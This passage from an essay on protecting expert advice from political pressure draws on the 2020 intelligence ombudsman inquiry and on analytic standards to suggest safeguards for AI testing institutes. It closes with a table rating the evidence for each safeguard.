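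Those rules leave more power with the chair and with the British government, which also provides the secretariat through AISI. AISI has an interest in the report treating AI risk as important, though there is no evidence that it has influenced the findings. A public record of comments and replies would be a useful check on the chair, the government and AISI, but the first full report, in January 2025, was published without one. But the lighter process is much faster. A second edition followed in February 2026, whereas a full climate assessment takes more than five years, by which time a report on AI would be badly out of date.

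### Standards and an ombudsman inside government

Government analysts can't be assigned to a different client, so they need protection from their superiors instead. In 2004, after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, Congress passed a law that reorganised US intelligence. The law also required common standards for analysis and someone to hear analysts' complaints about politicisation.

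The standards forbid analysts to tailor their assessments to an audience, and also require assessments to be timely and to use all available sources. Analysts must follow nine rules of good practice, which include explaining how certain they are, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives, and saying when and why a judgement has changed. The rule on changed judgements addresses one of Team B's better complaints, that the estimates of Soviet missile defence had changed without explanation.

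The complaints go to an ombudsman, who can hear both sides, open an inquiry and recommend changes. Barry Zulauf, who took the post in 2018, describes it in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* as a direct appointment by the director of national intelligence, who may also be the person analysts complain about.

In 2020 the ombudsmen of three agencies passed on complaints that officials were distorting analysis of foreign threats to the presidential election. The Senate intelligence committee asked Zulauf to investigate on 29 October, five days before the vote. In his answer, dated 6 January 2021, he reported that he had found politicization from above and below.

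Political appointees and senior officials pressed for reports that the White House would accept. Richard Grenell, the acting director of national intelligence, held up a memo on election threats for weeks, and the memo was edited in ways that appeared politically motivated. In March an official had delivered talking points that differed from the agencies' views, and Zulauf could find nobody who admitted writing them. Analysts also said that managers repeatedly weakened their conclusions about Russia and played up the threat from China.

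The pressure from below pushed in the opposite direction. Some analysts who studied China seemed reluctant to bring their findings forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies and didn't want their work to support them. In October two officers at the National Intelligence Council wrote a memo arguing that China might be doing more to influence the election than most analysts believed. CIA managers pressed council officials to withdraw their support for it. Some of those officials were on loan from the CIA and would have to return there. The council published the memo anyway.

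Zulauf also found that inconsistent definitions contributed to the dispute, independently of anyone's loyalties. The council had defined "influence" and "interference" for Russia in 2017 but never did so for China, so the two groups of analysts described similar activities in different terms. Policymakers noticed the difference and asked hard questions, which analysts mistook for political pressure. A testing institute could cause a similar dispute by defining "dangerous" differently for chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

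For other institutions, the most useful finding is that the interference was in the delays, the edits and the order of the findings, none of which a reader of the final text could see. A separate office checked the published reports against the analytic standards and found neither politicization nor a lack of objectivity. An AI institute that wants to detect such pressure should keep its drafts, record who asked for each change, and give instructions in writing. Zulauf recommended written instructions after hearing that officials had relied on verbal ones.

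Defense One (2021) presented the report as evidence that Trump's appointees had repackaged findings they disliked. According to The Washington Times (2021), John Ratcliffe, who had succeeded Grenell as director, cited it to support his view that the agencies were understating China's efforts. Each side's reading has a basis in the report but omits the half that did not support that side.

Zulauf criticised the office that had appointed him, even though its director controlled his post. But he could not question Grenell, who had already left, and he interviewed nobody outside the intelligence agencies. He reported two months after the election and two weeks before the administration ended. Ratcliffe accepted his recommendations, but the ombudsman's post did not protect the officials who lost their jobs over the Venezuela assessment in 2025. An ombudsman for an AI testing body would be more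 useful if the minister could not dismiss them and if they could report to the legislature in time to correct the advice.

### Which safeguard blocks which route

No single reform addresses every source of pressure on an adviser. The ratings below are for the evidence on whether each safeguard makes advice more accurate, and almost none of that evidence comes from the field of AI.

| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Evidence | How it fails |
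|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks | A company picks or rewards a lenient evaluator | Strong for factory audits, from a randomised trial; untested in AI | Nobody can re-measure the judgement, or a government adopts only some of the parts |
| AI evaluation clearinghouse | The same, across a whole industry | Indirect, from Gujarat | Companies opt out; officials or auditors control accreditation |
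| Disclosure of ties | A client trusts advice without knowing who paid for it | Mixed, from experiments | Advisers exaggerate and clients discount too little |
| Conflict-of-interest rules and recusal | A member decides something in which they have a stake | Mixed, from studies of drug committees | The panel loses expertise, or the stake covers the whole field |
| Published replies to reviewers | Authors ignore unwelcome criticism | Plausible, but without a controlled test | Authors give perfunctory replies that nobody reads |
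| Writers' control of the final text | Governments delete findings they dislike | A few cases, including the 2014 climate summary | Power moves to the chair and whoever chose the chair |
| Analytic standards | Analysts hide doubt or favour a policy | Weak; reports in 2020 passed despite interference | Inspectors see the final text but not the delays and edits |
| Ombudsman | Managers press analysts to change or drop findings | One well-documented inquiry | The inquiry comes too late, or officials ignore it |
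| Independent forecasting body | Ministers adjust forecasts to suit their plans | Moderate, from comparisons between countries and agencies | The government chooses agreeable members |
| Red team | An institution never hears the case against its own view | Mostly cautionary, from Team B | The client picks members who already agree with it |
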